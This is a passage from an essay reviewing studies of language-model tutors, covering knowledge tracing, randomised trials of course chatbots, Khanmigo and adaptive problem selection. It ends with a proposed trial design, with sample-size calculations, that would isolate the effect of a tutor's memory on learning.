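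Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, tested whether four larger open models, including a reasoning model, could predict if students would answer correctly on the American mathematics platform ASSISTments. The models' accuracy ranged from 52.3 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for always predicting a correct answer. They did no better with 400 past answers than with 50. Llama-3.3-70B predicted success far too often and caught only 12.6 per cent of the students' failures.

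The way the researchers chose the questions probably made these scores too low. From each block of ten problems, they took the student's first right answer and first wrong answer, if there were both. Strong and weak students would then each be right about half the time in the sample, so knowing a student's ability would hardly help predict their answers. A knowledge-tracing program might also have struggled on this sample, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

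The same study came closer to testing diagnosis by asking models to predict the exact answer a student would give. When the student's answer was wrong, the models predicted it between 3.7 and 13.5 per cent of the time. They were somewhat better at identifying common mistakes. Given a multiple-choice question, the best model picked the most popular wrong option 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 35.8 per cent for guessing. Worden and colleagues' example is the same sum as Ruth's, 1/2 + 1/3, with 2/5 as the tempting wrong answer. A model may well identify this as a common mistake but be unable to predict that Ruth will make it in session 20.

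Two studies from late 2025 disagree about how much training can improve a language model. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. DKT scored 0.83. Llama 3 8B scored 0.69 as released and 0.77 after training on students' answers. Llama's estimates also sometimes moved the wrong way, for example falling after the student got a problem right. If Ruth's tutor kept its learner record like this, it could become more likely to send her back to old work after she got a problem right.

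Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, got the opposite result. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on Eedi data, which predicted answers better than several neural knowledge-tracing programs. The advantage was greatest with students and questions that hadn't appeared in training. The results may differ because Norris and colleagues gave their models the full text of each question, while Hooshyar and colleagues gave Llama only the question's number and the name of the skill.

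The text may be most useful when a student starts a new topic, because a program that sees only right and wrong answers has very little information at that point. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, followed four knowledge-tracing methods over students' first eight problems on a skill. The predictions generally improved as students answered more problems. The skills included ratio and percentages, the topics of Ruth's entrance exam.

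But a prediction doesn't explain a mistake. After session 19, a knowledge-tracing program might give Ruth a 90 per cent chance of adding two fractions correctly. When she gets it wrong in session 20, the program can only lower its estimate. A language model given her working, her earlier answers and the program's estimate can identify this as an old mistake in a skill she seemed to have learned. The tutor could then set her 1/2 + 1/3 without the recipe. If she gets 5/6, she probably needs help with the word problem, and if she gets 2/5 again, the misconception has come back.

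## Whether memory and planning change what students learn

If the tutor works out why Ruth wrote 2/5, it can give her a better lesson. But the lesson has worked only if she can still add fractions later without the tutor. Few researchers check this. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors in Adak and colleagues' survey, 77 judged the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured how much people learned. Just one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

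Trials usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 56th, and a loss of 0.37 moves her to the 36th.

### A course tutor that lowered grades

In October 2026, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released two studies of AI tutors that seem to contradict each other (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In one, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the university in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of them to add an AI tutor. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and searched course materials that the instructor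 had picked.

Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the usual 5.

Students with access also did less in the university's online course system. They viewed fewer pages (down 0.37) and were active on fewer days (down 0.51). Their participation, which includes submitting assignments, taking quizzes and joining discussions, fell by 0.90. Some of the drop in page views is harmless, because a student can ask the tutor when an essay is due instead of looking it up, but asking the tutor a question doesn't replace taking a quiz.

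About 74 per cent of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions. Another 11 per cent were for practice or test preparation, and under 1 per cent were for feedback on the student's work.

The trial is smaller than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues randomised instructors and not students. Suppose a tenth of the variation in grades comes from differences between instructors, such as how strictly they mark. Thirty groups of about 79 students then carry roughly as much information as

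2,379 / (1 + 78 × 0.1) ≈ 270

students randomised one by one. Comparing sections of the same course helps, but one strict marker can still lower the grades of a whole section.

The paper's introduction does not state whether the tutor kept any information about a student between sessions. Even if the tutor did, the trial compared access to the tutor with no access, so it can't show how memory affects learning.

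### Tutors that students hardly use

Liu's other study followed 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, whose schools introduced a mathematics practice website called Goblins in 2025–26. Teachers assigned the problems, and an AI tutor helped with each step by text, voice or drawing. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the end-of-year test than similar students who used the site less or not at all.

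Nobody randomised how much the students practised, so keener students may have practised more and done better on the test anyway. The usage figures are more informative. According to Barshay, half of the students reached two problems a week, which is high for educational software. Only 6 per cent used the site for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation, which is close to the rule of thumb that about 5 per cent of students use such software as intended.

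Low use also limits what we can learn from a larger trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on the trial, which ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Low-performing students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial lessons, while a comparison group used other mathematics programs and had small-group teaching. The Khan group gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier studies suggest for Khan Academy practice.

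Khanmigo coached students without giving away answers, but students had to ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

A tutor's memory can't do much for students who don't talk to the tutor. Suppose memory would raise the scores of students who do by 0.20 standard deviations. If they are 5 per cent of the school, the school's average rises by 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for a trial of ordinary size to detect.

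### Choosing the next problem

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Taipei that avoided some of these difficulties by giving every student the same chatbot. Students at ten high schools took a Python course over five months in 2025. They all watched the same lectures and could ask the chatbot, a GPT-4o tutor, for help. Half of the students, chosen at random, worked through each module's problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each problem based on the student's earlier work.

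This directly tests part of the outer loop, the choice of what a student does next. The software treats that choice as the kind of planning problem Ruth's tutor faces, in which the student's knowledge is hidden. Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing would not have worked, because students rarely solved a problem on the first try and had to keep trying until they did. So a language model read each student's successive versions of the code and counted the serious attempts, ignoring changes such as corrected typing errors.

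The software assumes that the number of attempts a student needs falls with practice:

new *E* = *c* + (*E* − *c*) × e^(−*τ*(1.2 + *a*))

*E* is the expected number of attempts on a standard problem, *c* is the lowest number the student will reach, *τ* is her learning speed, and *a* is the difficulty of the problem she has just solved, from 0 to 3. If *E* starts at 6, *c* is 2 and *τ* is 0.2, solving an easy problem lowers *E* to 5.1, and solving a very hard one lowers it to 3.7.

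The software can't observe *c* or *τ*, so it keeps a set of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit her results. Its target is to give her medium problems once she has closed 40 per cent of the gap between her starting point and *c*, hard ones at 60 per cent and very hard ones at 80. Chung and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. Before each problem, the software simulates the next ten steps 50 times for each possible difficulty and picks the difficulty that keeps her closest to the target.

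At the end of the course, 770 students in the main analysis sat a written exam without any devices. Students given the adaptive sequence averaged 35.5 marks, and the others averaged 31.8. After adjusting for differences in background, the gain was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. The main analysis leaves out 154 final-year students, for whom the adaptive software started a month late. Including them reduces the gain to about 0.11 standard deviations, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

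Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, but the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant.

Chung and colleagues equate the Taipei gain of 0.15 standard deviations to six to nine months of schooling. Chung told The Hechinger Report, in *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026), that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". Accelerate, the organisation that commissioned the Goblins study, equated a gain of 0.11 to about three months. At that rate, the Taipei gain would be worth about four months, so the two gains are better compared in standard deviations.

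The reason the adaptive sequence helped is less clear. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent about an hour on each module and the other group half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues think better-matched problems kept students working. The adaptive group also got harder problems on average, and harder problems may simply take longer and teach more. The researchers tried to rule this out with data from a pilot course, but that analysis had only 28 students. The estimated effect of one extra level of difficulty was 0.42 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.36, so the true effect could be zero or very large.

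The software also made only a small share of the decisions that Ruth's tutor faces. The order of topics was fixed, and every student had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. In Ruth's case, similar software would choose how hard her next ratio problem should be, but someone else would already have decided to teach ratio that week.

A simpler rule for when students move on may also help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested one with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Some students had an AI tutor, and others had only conventional practice software. Half of each group had to answer three questions in a row correctly on a skill before moving on, as FutureEd explains in *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*.

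On a test a week later, combining the AI tutor with the three-in-a-row rule gave the most encouraging result, but the gain was only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised. To apply the rule, the software only needs to store the current run of right answers. The rule wouldn't help Ruth in session 22, because she had already passed that kind of test on mixed numbers in session 9.

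### Why these trials can't credit or blame memory

Giving students access to a chatbot has also had good results. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran a randomised trial with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Google DeepMind (2026) ran an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone in which students used Guided Learning, a teaching mode of its own Gemini model, in mathematics lessons.

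| Trial | What the treated group had | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A chatbot for the course | −0.37 in matching courses, −0.29 in all |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Chung and colleagues | Adaptive problems; both groups had the chatbot | +0.15 |
| Fischer and colleagues | An AI tutor as well as the textbook | +0.23 |
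| Google DeepMind | Guided Learning in class | +0.26 |

Besides the tutor's memory, the trials differ in at least four ways that affect learning, so comparing the best and worst results can't show whether memory made the difference.

One difference is how students used the tutors. In Sierra Leone, students used the tutor during lessons while teachers moved around the room to support them. Students in Tennessee also had lesson time, but each had to decide to ask Khanmigo for help.

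Tutors also differ in how readily they give answers. The Taipei chatbot was instructed to withhold them, while instructors in Maryland could set theirs to explain directly. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) suggests that the kind of help matters. It found that personalised explanations of students' errors had no detectable advantage over generic ones, and neither was reliably better than just showing the right answer. A tutor that stepped in after each error and used questions to lead the student to the answer did improve learning, though students spent nearly twice as long practising. A tutor could therefore remember all of Ruth's mistakes and still not help her learn more, if it only used them to write explanations she skims.

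A tutor can also displace other study, as may have happened in Maryland, where students took part less in their courses. But in Fischer and colleagues' trial, access to the tutor did not reduce students' reading effort. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

How much the software's memory helps also depends on whether a teacher is involved. In Arizona, teachers chose the problems, so a teacher who remembered that a child had struggled with mixed numbers could assign more of them. The software's memory would then add little, even if it worked well. A child working alone at home would depend on it much more.

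### Removing the memory and nothing else

To measure the effect of memory, researchers would have to give two groups of students the same language model and let only one group's tutor remember its students. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with real students, although software tests have come close.

When Wu and colleagues removed the dated notes from TASA but kept the same language model, the simulated students' gains fell from 54–62 per cent of the possible improvement to 47–57 per cent. Removing *DeepTutor*'s memory of the learner lowered its rubric marks most for personalisation and for matching practice to the learner's level. Those marks don't measure learning.

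Chung and colleagues used simulations to separate the sources of information more finely. They scored each version of their software by how closely it matched problems to a simulated student's level, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed order of problems | 0.578 |
| Adaptive, with no earlier data | 0.843 |
| Adaptive, with data from other students | 0.926 |
| Adaptive, with the student's own earlier record as well | 0.942 |
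| The same, but looking only one problem ahead | 0.931 |

The student's own record from earlier modules added 0.016, much less than data from other students did. One likely reason is that the software learns quickly from a student's first few problems in a module, so her older record adds little. Looking further ahead added 0.011. These results come from a simulator built on the software's own assumptions and tested on ten students' data. The simulated students also don't forget, so the simulator leaves out the situation in which Ruth's old record should help most.

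### A trial that could isolate memory

A better trial would vary two things separately: whose record the chatbot reads, and for whom the software chooses the problems.

| | Problems chosen for another pupil | Problems chosen for this pupil |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot reads a typical pupil's record** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Chatbot reads this pupil's record** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The typical record would describe what most pupils know at that point in the course. Without this comparison, a chatbot with a record might do better just because it had more information about how children learn fractions. The borrowed sequence of problems would come from a pupil in an earlier class with a similar starting score, so both halves of the trial would get equally hard problems on average. Chung and colleagues couldn't ensure this with a fixed order. All four groups would have the same language model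 version, instructions and amount of lesson time.

The trial should last at least as long as Ruth's course. Her old misconception took more than five weeks to come back, so a trial of a few weeks would miss most relapses like hers. Chung and colleagues note that 31 of the 44 learning studies in a recent review of ChatGPT in education lasted eight weeks or less.

The main outcome should be a written test taken without AI four weeks after the last lesson and marked by people who don't know which group a pupil was in. It should include skills from early in the course and some unfamiliar problems. Comparing the results with those of a test given straight after the last lesson would show how much pupils had forgotten.

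For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent level, the number of pupils who must finish the trial is

*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *R*²) / *d*²

*R*² is the share of the variation in scores that background information, such as earlier attainment, can predict. In Taipei it was about 0.25, and the researchers had to leave out about 26 per cent of the students who enrolled. With the same figures, the trial would need:

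| Effect to detect | Pupils who finish | Pupils to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1,047 | 1,415 |
| 0.10 | 2,355 | 3,182 |
| 0.05 | 9,419 | 12,728 |

These totals cover all four groups, because every pupil counts in both comparisons. The researchers would compare groups 3 and 4 with groups 1 and 2 to measure the effect of memory, and groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3 to measure the effect of the choice of problems. Testing whether memory helps more when the problems also suit the pupil would take four times as many pupils to detect an effect of the same size.

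An effect of 0.10 is a sensible target. The Taipei software had an effect of 0.15, but it changed every problem a student saw, whereas a chatbot's memory matters only when a student talks to the chatbot. Even the Taipei trial was rather small, with a standard error of 0.067 and only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15.

If half of the pupils ignored the chatbot, the average effect would halve and the researchers would need four times as many pupils to detect it. So the lessons should take place in class, with a short chatbot conversation in each one. Randomising pupils within each class would avoid the Maryland trial's problem with differences between instructors. There is little risk of one group's tutor helping pupils in the other group, because a tutor's record of one pupil is of no use to another.

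A null result could mean either that the record doesn't matter or that the chatbot misread it, as models often did in LongTutor. To tell these apart, teachers could read a random sample of lessons alongside each pupil's record, without knowing which group the pupil was in, and mark whether the tutor had used the relevant information from the record.
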